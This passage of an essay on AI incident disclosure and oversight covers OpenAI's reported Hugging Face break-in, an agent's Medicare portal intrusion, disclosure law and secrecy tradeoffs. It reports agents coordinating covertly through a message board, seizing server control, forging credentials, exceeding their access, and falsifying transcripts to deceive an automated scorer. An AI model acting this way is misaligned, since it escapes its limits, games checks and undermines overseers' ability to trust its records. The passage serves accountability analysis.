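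OpenAI's and Hugging Face's dates mostly agree. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions, which begins on 9 July because it includes the agents' route through other companies' systems. OpenAI counts from 11 July, when the agents first got secrets out of Hugging Face's servers. The sources differ by a day on when OpenAI enquired as a customer. Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, gives 16 July, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, while the later technical report gives 17 July.

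OpenAI went public on 21 July, a day after making the connection. OpenAI (2026) at first described one of the two models as "an even more capable pre-release model", then corrected this on 28 July, explaining that it was an internal research prototype never meant for release. The same update disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on four other services, which OpenAI did not name. Quartz (2026) relays a Reuters report in which an unnamed source identified one as Modal, a company that runs other people's software. OpenAI's August report names Modal and quotes its assurance that the intruder had not compromised its platform, but still calls another service "Organization 1". Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such revisions are not a failure of reporting if the company dates them, as OpenAI did, because readers can then see what it knew at each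 point.

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, The National (2026) could not establish whether the company had informed American federal authorities. The FBI declined to comment, and OpenAI had not replied.

### What OpenAI knew in June

OpenAI had several chances to intervene before the break-in at Hugging Face. By its own account, agents in training began leaving each other notes in Artifactory in May. On 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in, some of them accessed the internet, found exposed Hugging Face tokens and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this incident and the break-in are connected. Around the same time, an internal team saw agents using Artifactory as a message board and accessing the internet without permission.

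On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged an agent probing the research network. Responders traced the probing to ExploitGym and worked out that agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity caused an Artifactory outage. Staff investigating it found that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory, so they took it offline, rebuilt it and fixed the security holes they knew about. They restarted the cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

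On 6 July, a day after finding the compromise, OpenAI reported the flaw in Artifactory to its maker, JFrog. Software companies have an established custom for reporting such flaws, and it worked. No equivalent custom existed for reporting that a group of agents had organised themselves and seized a server. OpenAI writes that the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Two weeks before the break-in, the responders had seen enough to describe the problem fairly well, but their description did not reach more senior staff. A published system card could not have included it, because the people who approve system cards presumably didn't know.

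Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. It also claims that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may well be true, but outsiders have not been able to check it.

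### What the outside investigators could see

On 26 August OpenAI published its findings in 37 pages. METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, released a 91-page analysis on the same day (Fortune, 2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote the analysis, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, after working at OpenAI's offices for six days, and took no payment for it.

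The investigators had good access by the standards of the field. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. They questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and used about $400,000 in free computing credits to analyse the data. OpenAI had planned only one two-day visit. For the first two visits the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. On the third they received 1,196, some of them duplicates, chosen because the agents had used the message board. The investigators revised their report substantially after each return visit, so the public would have a noticeably worse account if they had published after the first two days.

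OpenAI's account is strongest on the technical steps, many of which it dates to the minute. Wijk and colleagues concentrate on how the agents organised themselves and why. They found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. One agent, calling itself PHASEONE, coordinated much of the work and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents agreed to ruin their own chances on a task to gather information for the others.

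The two accounts differ most on motive. In July OpenAI wrote that the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions, and in August it still described the whole episode as a by-product of models trying to solve the tests. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents went in mainly for clues about how an automated scorer worked. In ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a program and bring back a secret string, called a flag, as proof. This is impossible for an estimated 30 to 40% of the target programs. Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate flags without doing the exercise, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating.

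Developers can't solve this problem by protecting the answers better, because these agents already had a way to produce answers and were trying to fool the examiner. Some therefore learned to falsify their own records, so that a transcript showed one command while the agent ran another. At least 96 transcripts contained such fakes. The ones that Wijk and colleagues found were all small, obvious trials, but they may have missed better ones. Investigators and later historians who rely on an agent's transcript need to know that it may be false.

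The outside investigation had real limits, and its authors are candid about them:

- They could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents involved, and could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.
- There was far too much material for three people, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. It made errors that they were slow to catch. It was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and they cannot rule out that it misled them.
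- OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered and could remove any non-public information from the text. The investigators could state whether it had removed anything important, and they wrote that it had not, except where they noted otherwise. One of the noted cuts concerns how the internal model was trained and used.
- The earlier incidents in training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation were all out of scope.

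The last of these matters most for accountability. Everything above about what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June comes from OpenAI. The security firm CrowdStrike validated key findings, but OpenAI had hired it to assist OpenAI's lawyers. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not confirm its claims.

METR wants much more access in future investigations. According to The Decoder, it thinks a thorough investigation requires the ability to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour and search the training data for similar incidents. Searching the training data would have been an obvious step, because OpenAI says it trained its internal model for persistence and for working with other agents.

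### Eighty-four days

The Medicare case was much smaller, and OpenAI handled it worse. Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, has a website where researchers can look up statistics. On 18 June an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines when the site blocked its access to some information. The agent bypassed the block and read non-public files. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that it also wrote files to an internal server. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI's statement that the agent had seen aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that a review found no evidence of access to patient records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

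Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach while in New York on 23 September, which was already 24 September in Australia and 98 days after the breach. Neither OpenAI nor the government noticed it for the first 54 days. OpenAI discovered it on 11 August, during the review of its agents' behaviour that followed the Hugging Face incident, and took another 30 days to tell anyone in Australia. It wrote to an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for the site, keeps for reports of security flaws. Services Australia passed the message to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-intelligence agency, five days later, and Albanese told the public nine days after that.

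Albanese complained mostly about the middle period, with good reason. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also wanted to know why the government's systems had missed the intrusion. Hugging Face, by contrast, had caught a far more elaborate attack within days.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, explained the delay to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes him as saying that staff had thought of the matter as "a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. This explains the choice of mailbox better than it explains the 30-day delay. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports him as saying the company had learned that it is better to inform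 people "even with partial information", which suggests that the delay arose because staff were waiting until they understood more.

OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face within a day of the alert, when it also knew very little. It may have acted faster in that case because it could not cancel Hugging Face's credentials without the company's help, whereas it could investigate the Medicare breach, at least from its own side, without contacting the Australian government. If so, good intentions don't ensure that a company will promptly notify victims whose help it doesn't need, and a fixed deadline would help more.

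OpenAI has since become faster at reporting accidents. Kwon testified that an alarm now sounds when a model in training uses the internet in a way it should not, and that the alarm had let the company warn the New South Wales government of another hack within 48 hours.

### The other developers

Anthropic disclosed its own cases on 30 July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian inquiry that the company had later searched "hundreds of millions of transcripts" for more cases and found nothing like the Medicare breach. A search on that scale is evidently feasible, but outsiders have only Anthropic's word for the result.

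Meta followed with a disclosure on 5 August. Google confirmed its case from May only in September, after the press had reported it. The press also exposed another OpenAI case. Sputnik's *Australian Prime Minister Says OpenAI Hacked Medicare* (2026) relays a Reuters report that OpenAI agents took over a German website in the spring and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet unfriendly to American companies, but the report is consistent with OpenAI's own descriptions of agents setting up message boards.

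### Would SB 53 have required a report?

Most of these cases probably did not qualify as critical safety incidents under the law. Three of the law's four kinds of incident require actual harm, and the public accounts of the OpenAI cases mention no injuries and nothing near $1 billion of damage. Loss of control is not enough on its own, although OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense.

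A model's deception of its developer can be reportable even if it causes no harm. The model must have been trying to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, and its behaviour must show materially increased catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face case is hard to classify, and a lawyer could argue over every part of the definition.

The agents forged administrator credentials to get past OpenAI's controls, but it is unclear from the text whether tricking a developer's computer amounts to deceiving the developer. The falsified transcripts are closer to deceiving the developer. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents meant to fool the automated scorer rather than a person, but the scorer was checking their work on OpenAI's behalf and might well count as monitoring. OpenAI could reply that a hacking test invites such behavior, but that seems weak, since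 ExploitGym's instructions told agents to use only the intended weakness. As for catastrophic risk, OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", though it stresses that these models lacked the safeguards on the models it offers customers.

The state official who thought the break-in fell below the threshold may have been right, but the evidence published on 26 August makes the opposite view at least defensible. A fifteen-day deadline counted from 20 July would have fallen on 4 August, and the outside investigators had only agreed their terms with OpenAI on 29 July. OpenAI would have had to decide whether its models had deceived it before anyone from outside had finished reading the transcripts.

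The agent that got into Medicare got past an Australian server's defences, but nothing published suggests that it deceived OpenAI, so OpenAI would not have had to report the incident. The same is probably true of the New South Wales incident. Even if the law had applied, OpenAI would have had to report to California's emergency services office within 15 days, by 26 August, but the incident rules would not have required it to tell Australia.

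Anthropic also seems not to have been required to report its cases, because a model can reach a real network through a misconfigured test without deceiving anyone. It is unclear whether the German website case had to be reported. Agents that talk to each other on a site their developer isn't watching have escaped some of its monitoring, but they may not have deceived anyone. Meta and Google would have had to report their cases only if those cases involved serious harm or a model deceiving the company.

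So the definition excludes most of the year's known accidents, and New York's nearly identical clause on deception will leave much the same gap in January 2027. A legislature could close it fairly simply by requiring a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to somebody else's system, whether or not it does damage, much as aviation authorities collect reports of near misses. Developers could easily recognise such an event, whereas "materially increased catastrophic risk" requires a judgement they have strong reasons to avoid making. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory disclosure because it would set "clear expectations".

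### The official inquiries

Once the Australian government knew, it quickly set up a taskforce to review how it handles incidents involving AI and began a forensic investigation with help from the Signals Directorate. The minister for government services asked for the old portal's data to be moved to a better-protected site, one of the few concrete safety improvements outside the AI companies to follow from any of these disclosures. Sam Altman declined to attend the parliamentary hearing, which produced an apology and some specific commitments, including regular updates to anyone OpenAI's agents affect. The Straits Times reports that the government is considering further regulation.

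Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that US Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September. A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that this investigation was already under way when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so the accidents did not start it, though they may have sharpened it.

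California's October subpoena may be the most useful of these, because it can cover the matters that OpenAI kept out of the outside investigation. OpenAI did not say in its report why on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June or whom they told. The answers are probably in messages that its staff wrote that day.

### Who found what

No regulator discovered any of these cases. Hugging Face detected its own break-in, and OpenAI identified the culprit. OpenAI also found the Medicare breach, but the Australian government announced it. Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own cases. Reporters found Google's case and the German website before the developers had publicised them.

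Developers therefore did more to bring the accidents to light than a cynic would expect, but much of this came after 16 July and because of what happened then. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review it began after the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic ran its search of transcripts for the same reason. Agents had been getting into places they shouldn't since at least April, but the public had heard nothing about it before 16 July. One victim, which had good monitoring and was willing to publish before it knew who had attacked it, seems to have prompted a large part of the year's disclosures.

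The Australian government had not noticed an intruder on its own website, and a small business with no security team would be even less likely to notice one. In such cases, the developer's logs may be the only evidence of an intrusion. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI is checking its agents' tests as far back as November 2025.

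## What cannot safely be published, and how detail is limited

The details OpenAI cut from the outside report on the Hugging Face break-in included how it had trained and used its internal model. A reader of the published version cannot tell whether the missing text would have helped a criminal, helped a competitor or just embarrassed OpenAI.

Developers have four legitimate reasons to withhold information. Publishing it might help someone cause harm, invalidate a test, reveal a trade secret, or lead rivals to speed up development.

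### Detail that helps someone do harm

The case for secrecy is strongest in biology. If a developer finds that its model can help someone plan the release of a dangerous pathogen, the public needs to know the finding, how good the evidence is and what the company did about it, but not the model's answers. For example, outsiders can assess Anthropic's plant-disease exercise, described earlier, from the number of teams, their hours and their grades, without reading the plans.

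Software flaws are easier to disclose safely than pathogen recipes because the flaws can be repaired. A developer whose model finds a hole in a web browser can tell the browser's maker, wait for the repair and then publish. A workable recipe for a pathogen may stay dangerous for decades, so it may never be safe to publish.

Among safeguards, Charnock and colleagues distinguish alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from monitors and classifiers, which catch particular violations. Describing how a company trains a model to follow written principles will generally not expose a specific weakness, but describing its monitoring setup might. Security engineers have long objected to this kind of secrecy because someone will eventually work out the design, so a safeguard should be good enough to survive that. This is a good argument against hiding a safeguard's general design, but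 a much weaker one against hiding a list of known weaknesses that the company has not yet fixed.

Secrecy also protects companies whose safeguards are poor. A developer with an excellent monitor and one with hardly any monitoring can both write that they withhold details for security reasons. Readers of the redacted version can't tell whether the missing details are dangerous or just embarrassing, though someone who has read the full text usually can.

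### Tests that models may learn

Developers train models on large parts of the internet, so a published test may end up in the training data. Suppose a model can answer 40% of a 100-question test without having seen it. If it has memorised the answers to 30 questions chosen at random, it gets those right along with 40% of the other 70, so its score rises from 40 to 58 with no improvement in ability.

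If a model has seen test material during training, its results can mislead in either direction. Memorised answers to questions about dangerous subjects make it look more dangerous than it is, so the company errs on the side of caution, although the test soon stops measuring anything. In tests of behaviour, the model can look safer than it is. For example, if it has read about a sabotage test, it may recognise the test and behave well only during it.

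This is a good reason to keep the questions private, but not to hide the subject of the test, the number of questions, the grading method or the score. A developer can also publish a few sample questions and release the rest once it has replaced the test. Until then, outsiders cannot judge whether the questions are good. The analyst who doubted OpenAI's biological tests of o1-preview could do so only because OpenAI had shared them.

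Secrecy about training data makes it harder to detect whether a model was trained on material from its tests. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) summarises a court brief in which researchers and two AI policy groups warn that undisclosed training data can conceal such contamination. If a developer keeps both its tests and its training data private, outsiders cannot check whether they overlap.

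Keeping a test off the internet may no longer be enough to protect it, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how a test was scored.

### Trade secrets and xAI's case against California

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it, and that its owner takes steps to protect. A lawsuit over California's AB 2013 is now testing how far trade secret law protects AI developers. The law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of its training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, their size, whether they include copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned them.

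According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), the law covers releases since January 2022 and, unlike SB 53's heavier duties, applies to companies of any size. It has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its general unfair competition law.

Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025 and posted a limited summary the next day. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) asked the court to suspend enforcement while the case continued, on three constitutional grounds:

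- **Property.** The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property without compensation. xAI says the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are trade secrets. The owner of a secret has the right to exclude everyone else from it, and publication would end that right for good.
- **Speech.** The law compels xAI to speak, so xAI wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, under which California would have to show a compelling interest and a rule that closely fits it. xAI adds that customers care about how well a model performs, and that only competitors have the skill and motive to use details about data.
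- **Vagueness.** The law does not define "dataset" or explain how detailed a high-level summary must be, which in xAI's view forces developers to reveal too much in order to be safe.

California answers that the summaries are factual information about a product, which the state can require under a less demanding legal test. It says the summaries help people compare AI systems and judge where a system's biases or limits might come from. It also says that xAI has not identified any specific secret it would have to publish.

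Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI the injunction on 4 March 2026. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) sets out his reasons. He accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but xAI had not claimed that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him criticizing xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". On speech, he applied an intermediate test and found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, but an injunction requires a likelihood. He was not persuaded that the summaries would be useless to consumers. On the claim that the law was vague, he noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty.

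xAI appealed, and argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. At the hearing on 18 November, the judges seemed sceptical and cited their court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. But Popular AI reports that one of them, Danielle Forrest, also asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand information ends. The court had published no decision by 28 November. The law remains in force in the meantime, and because the appeal concerns only temporary relief, the constitutional claims could stay open for a long time.

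I think xAI's position is weak when applied to the summaries developers publish now, but potentially much stronger for anything more detailed. Mother Jones' *Center for Investigative Reporting Files Brief in xAI's Lawsuit* says Anthropic and OpenAI are complying with the law, although its publisher is suing OpenAI and filed a brief against xAI. OpenAI's summary lists public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. A rival learns almost nothing from this, and neither does an illustrator who wants to know whether a model trained on her drawings. OpenAI could publish this summary safely, but that doesn't show that a company could safely publish the exact mixture of its data.

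The ruling could affect much more than training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad free-speech ruling for xAI would also endanger SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws. Even the intermediate test would give companies firmer grounds to sue and delay a law. California therefore wants the most lenient test, rational basis. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) also supports a relaxed standard for laws that require accurate information about commercial products, although the institute mainly defends free speech.

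### News that speeds up rivals

A disclosure that is harmless to the company making it can still make the whole industry less careful. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, argues that the effect depends on what developers are open about. Openness about safety measures and the goals of an AI system is plausibly good for both present and future generations, but openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could tighten competition around the time advanced AI arrives.

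A developer that is a year ahead of its nearest rival can spend three months on a safety method and still finish first. If openness lets the rival catch up to within a month, the developer would lose the race by spending those three months. Bostrom fears a race so close that nobody can win it while using any safety method that causes delay or limits performance. He expects the short-term effects of openness to be mostly good, so his argument concerns a particular period and particular kinds of information.

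In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a similar worry mathematically. Several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, set at random between zero and a maximum, and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. For example, a team with a capability of 1.5 and a safety level of 0.6 scores 0.9. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

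A safe victory is worth 1 to the team that wins, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams with a maximum capability of 2 and full enmity. What they do depends on what they know:

- **Nobody knows any capability, even their own.** If both choose safety level *s*, each has an even chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount *d* raises a team's chance of winning by about *d*/2, which is worth *s* × *d*/2. But it also makes a win less valuable, which costs *d*/2. The cost is larger whenever *s* is below 1, so both teams choose full safety and the risk of disaster is zero.
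- **Each knows only its own capability.** In equilibrium, each team sets its safety level at half its capability. The more capable team wins. Its capability averages 4/3, so its safety level averages 2/3 and the risk is 33%.
- **Everyone knows everything.** The team behind has nothing to lose and is ready to abandon safety altogether, so the leader can afford only as much safety as it has lead. With capabilities of 1.5 and 0.9, the leader chooses 0.6 and the risk is 40%. Over all possible pairs of capabilities, the average is 42%.

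Other settings give different numbers:

| Maximum capability | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the danger increases as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row here, but it isn't a realistic option, because developers test their models all the time and know their own capabilities fairly well. The relevant comparison for disclosure is therefore between the fourth and fifth columns, where the risk can rise, stay the same or fall. It falls in the last row because a leader that can see it is well ahead can be careful, whereas one that cannot see its rival has to allow for the possibility that the rival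 is close.

The race is also extreme, since the smallest lead decides everything. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* compares the same three states of knowledge and finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes a large difference to the chance of winning. Today, several developers can sell models at the same time, so second place is worth a lot. That might change if one of them expected its next model to decide the race.

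The main objection to secrecy is that rivals may assume the worst. Teams in the race model know the range of possible capabilities, but real companies misjudge each other. If the leader with a capability of 1.5 wrongly believed its rival was at 1.4 instead of 0.9, it would choose a safety level of 0.1, and the risk would be 90% instead of 40%. Something like this happened in the late 1950s, when many American politicians and officials believed the Soviet Union was well ahead in long-range missiles. It had very few, but the belief helped justify a large American build-up.

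*AI race*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, adds that if many people believed ignorance was beneficial, this could encourage a culture of secrecy and make it harder for rivals to trust one another. Companies would find it very difficult to keep an agreement to slow down if none of them could see what the others were doing.

I don't think either argument wins in general. The worry about races is a fairly good reason to withhold methods and the timing of future training runs, but a poor reason to withhold the safety results of a model that the company is already advertising, because rivals have heard about its capabilities. When Anthropic announced that Claude leads 26% of its research and development, it gave competitors about as strong a reason to hurry as any risk report would.

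### Limiting detail, step by step

Developers can usually publish some of the information that they cannot publish in full. For example, Charnock and colleagues ask what share of a company's internal inference (the computing it uses to run models for its own purposes) goes to models that do sensitive work such as AI research. A rising share may be a sign that AI is taking over research, but publishing it could reveal the company's strategy or spur on its rivals.

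Suppose a developer used 25,000 chip-hours a day on internal inference in February, with 30% going to these models. By May it was using 50,000 a day, with 62% going to them.

A company can keep a question in its public report but redact the answer and explain why. It might write that the exact figure would reveal its research plans and that the regulator has it. This is better than omitting the question, because readers know that the figure exists and who has seen it. But if the company publishes the figure when it is stable and withholds it one month, rivals will guess that it jumped. To avoid this, the company needs to decide which answers to withhold before it knows what they are. Readers also have to take the stated reason on trust.

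Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing normalised figures or high-level summaries. The company could publish a range, such as 50–75%, or an index on which February is 100 and May is 207. The range would hide smaller changes. The index would hide the level but still show that it had doubled, which is the part most likely to alarm a rival. Neither would show the total computing these models used, which rose roughly fourfold, from 7,500 chip-hours a day to 31,000.

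An industry-wide average reveals less about each company, but it can also hide an outlier. If one company is at 80% and five are at 20%, the average is 30%. If only two companies report, however, each can work out the other's figure from the average and its own.

Under tiered disclosure, the public gets the range, the regulator gets the exact share, the total and a breakdown by task, and an external reviewer gets the computer logs behind those figures. Charnock and colleagues point out that auditors in other industries already have secure ways to transfer such documents. But each extra recipient is another possible source of leaks.

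Deciding who qualifies for each tier can be the hardest part. In December 2011 a US biosecurity advisory board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish two studies of bird flu without the details that would let someone repeat them. Public-health researchers with a good reason to see those details were supposed to get them privately. No workable system for this existed, and a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that nobody could create one quickly. The board reversed its advice the next month, and both studies appeared in full. A developer that promises to share sensitive findings with "trusted parties" should choose those parties and set up the procedure before it has findings to share.

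A company can delay publication of sensitive information, for example by giving a figure to the regulator now and publishing it a year later. Charnock and colleagues recommend a short delay of this kind for information about which internal models belong to the same family as public ones. The right length depends on why the information is sensitive. A software flaw can stay secret until the fix is released, and a research plan until rivals can no longer gain much from it. The company should set the publication date in advance, or it may keep finding reasons to wait.

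In an attestation, the external reviewer compares the company's figure with the logs for a sample of days, checks which models the company counted, and signs a public statement that the true share falls within the published range. The reviewer should also confirm that the company used the same definition in February, because moving a few models from one category to the other could create or hide a large change. Attestation takes money and staff time, and the public has to trust the reviewer's competence and independence. It also answers only the question the reviewer was hired to answer, so a reviewer who confirms the figure for May may miss the company's most worrying work if it happened in April.

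| Who | What they get in this example | When | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | A range of 50–75%, the reason for withholding the exact share, and the reviewer's statement | June | Readers can't tell 51% from 74% or see the total |
| The regulator | 62%, the totals and a breakdown by task | June | The public can't judge the regulator's response |
| The external reviewer | The logs, and answers from staff | Before publication | Fees, staff time and another possible leak |
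| The public, later | 62% and the totals | June of the next year | The company may have replaced the models by then |

Confidential reporting can work well for oversight. An official who sees the share double in three months can ask what the models are doing and who reviews their work. But if the official asks nothing, people outside can't tell whether the regulator examined the figure and found it harmless or never read the report, so they can judge neither the company nor the regulator. A regulator could reduce this problem without revealing any company's figures by publishing how many reports it received, how many it questioned and how often a company changed something as a result.

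Delayed release also helps with this. In June of the next year, it would be too late to question how the company had used those models in May. But a historian could establish roughly when AI began to do most of the company's research, and anyone could compare the 62% with what the company and the regulator said publicly at the time.

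## How blame and liability affect what is written down

Confidential or delayed disclosure helps only if the records contain frank statements, and people write less frankly when they expect a court to read them. Suppose a researcher at a frontier developer tells her manager, two days before a release, that she doubts a biological test measured what the company is about to claim it did. The manager can act on the message, an external reviewer could learn a lot from it, and a historian might find it more useful than the system card. But if the model later helps someone cause harm, the same message is evidence that the company knew of the doubt and went ahead. A lawyer may read it to a jury and question the researcher about it.

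Juries can be hard on companies that write down their reasoning. In 1973 Edward Ivey, an engineer at General Motors, estimated that deaths in fuel fires cost the company about $2.40 per car. Lawyers used his memo in 1999, when a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.9 billion to six people burned in a Chevrolet, a sum the judge later cut sharply. For *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist Kip Viscusi asked almost 500 people eligible for jury service to set damages against a carmaker that had left out a safety improvement. They tended to punish the company more if it had weighed the cost of the improvement against the lives at stake.

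A more recent case showed people in the AI industry that their private writing can be used in court. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's lawyer questioned OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, about a 2017 entry in his personal journal that read "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026), a judge had already ordered OpenAI to hand over the journal in the copyright cases. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026) reports that in May she also ordered the company to produce depositions from the Musk case. OpenAI beat Musk at trial, but Brockman's colleagues who keep diaries may still have become more careful about what they write.

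### Three ways to leave less evidence

People who fear a lawsuit can write less and settle their doubts by phone. They can also choose words that will look good in court, or copy in a lawyer so that the company can claim the message is privileged, since American courts let a company withhold confidential messages that it sends to get legal advice. The company can also delete messages sooner.

| Response | What safety oversight loses | What accountability loses | What history loses |
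|---|---|---|---|
| Write less | Reviewers, and colleagues who were not in the room, never learn of the doubt | Courts have to rely on witnesses' memories | The reasons for a decision, once the people who made it forget or die |
| Write for the lawyer | Warnings become vague, and fewer people see them | The company can withhold real legal advice, and may try to withhold much else | Papers may survive, but closed to readers and carefully worded |
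| Delete sooner | Staff cannot search old problems for a pattern | The evidence may be gone before anyone knows to ask for it | The record itself, permanently |

Writing less is the hardest of these to detect, because no file is missing. The other two leave traces, and Google's antitrust cases exposed both. 404 Media's *Here's 22 Examples of Google Employees Trying to Avoid Creating Evidence* describes a programme, "communicate with care", that told employees to address emails to a lawyer, mark them as privileged and ask the lawyer a question. Edelman's *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful* cites chief executive Sundar Pichai's admission that he had marked emails privileged just to indicate they were confidential.

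### Google's deleted chats

Google had deleted employees' chats since 2008, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge who ruled against Google is 'taken aback' by its efforts*. Chats with the history setting off disappeared after 24 hours. 404 Media quotes Google's explanation that it kept only useful data and that such messages were like a telephone call. Short retention protects employees' privacy and leaves less for a hacker to steal. But a company that expects a lawsuit has a legal duty to preserve relevant evidence, and three federal judges criticised Google over this.

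In March 2023, Judge James Donato found that Google "fell strikingly short" of its duty to preserve chats in a case the games company Epic had brought over the Play store. Legal Dive, which reports the finding, says he told jurors to assume the lost chats were unfavourable to Google. But Edelman quotes him as calling this a "permissive" inference, which means jurors could make that assumption but did not have to. The jurors ruled against Google that December, and nobody can tell how much the missing chats contributed.

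Judge Amit Mehta, who decided the Google search case in August 2024, wrote that he was "taken aback by the lengths to which Google goes" to avoid a paper trail. The Department of Justice had told him that Google kept deleting chats for nearly four years while under investigation, and stopped only just before the department asked for sanctions. Mehta imposed no sanctions because they would not have changed his finding that Google was liable. He warned that a company that relies on its employees to preserve evidence does so "at its own peril".

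PYMNTS reports that Leonie Brinkema, the judge in the advertising case, suggested before the trial that significant evidence might have been lost. In her 2025 ruling she wrote that Google's disregard of the rules "may well be sanctionable", but she did not sanction the company either, because the surviving evidence was enough to find against it.

This is a weak deterrent. Deleting messages may win the case for the company, and it leaves the company no worse off if the surviving documents prove the case anyway. A presumption that the lost messages were unfavorable to the company would remove that advantage, but under federal rules a court can require this presumption for electronic messages only if it finds that the company meant to deprive the other side of them.

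The three cases concerned search, an app store and advertising, and none of the judges considered AI safety. The 24-hour default applied generally, so many casual messages among Google's AI researchers from those years were probably deleted too. This is an inference, and no public evidence shows that any of those messages contained an ignored warning or reported a failed safety test.

### Signal and disappearing email

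Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*, describes AI as an industry run on "auto-deleting Signal chats, house parties, and Twitter anons", where nobody seems to write anything down. (Signal is an encrypted messaging app.) He worries that people will know as little about the race to build advanced AI as they would about the Apollo programme if it had left no contemporary records. Roose talks to many insiders, but this is his impression, and he is promoting a book that would fill the gap. His own sources speak to him on condition that he does not name them, which may make his history franker but makes it of little use for holding anyone responsible.

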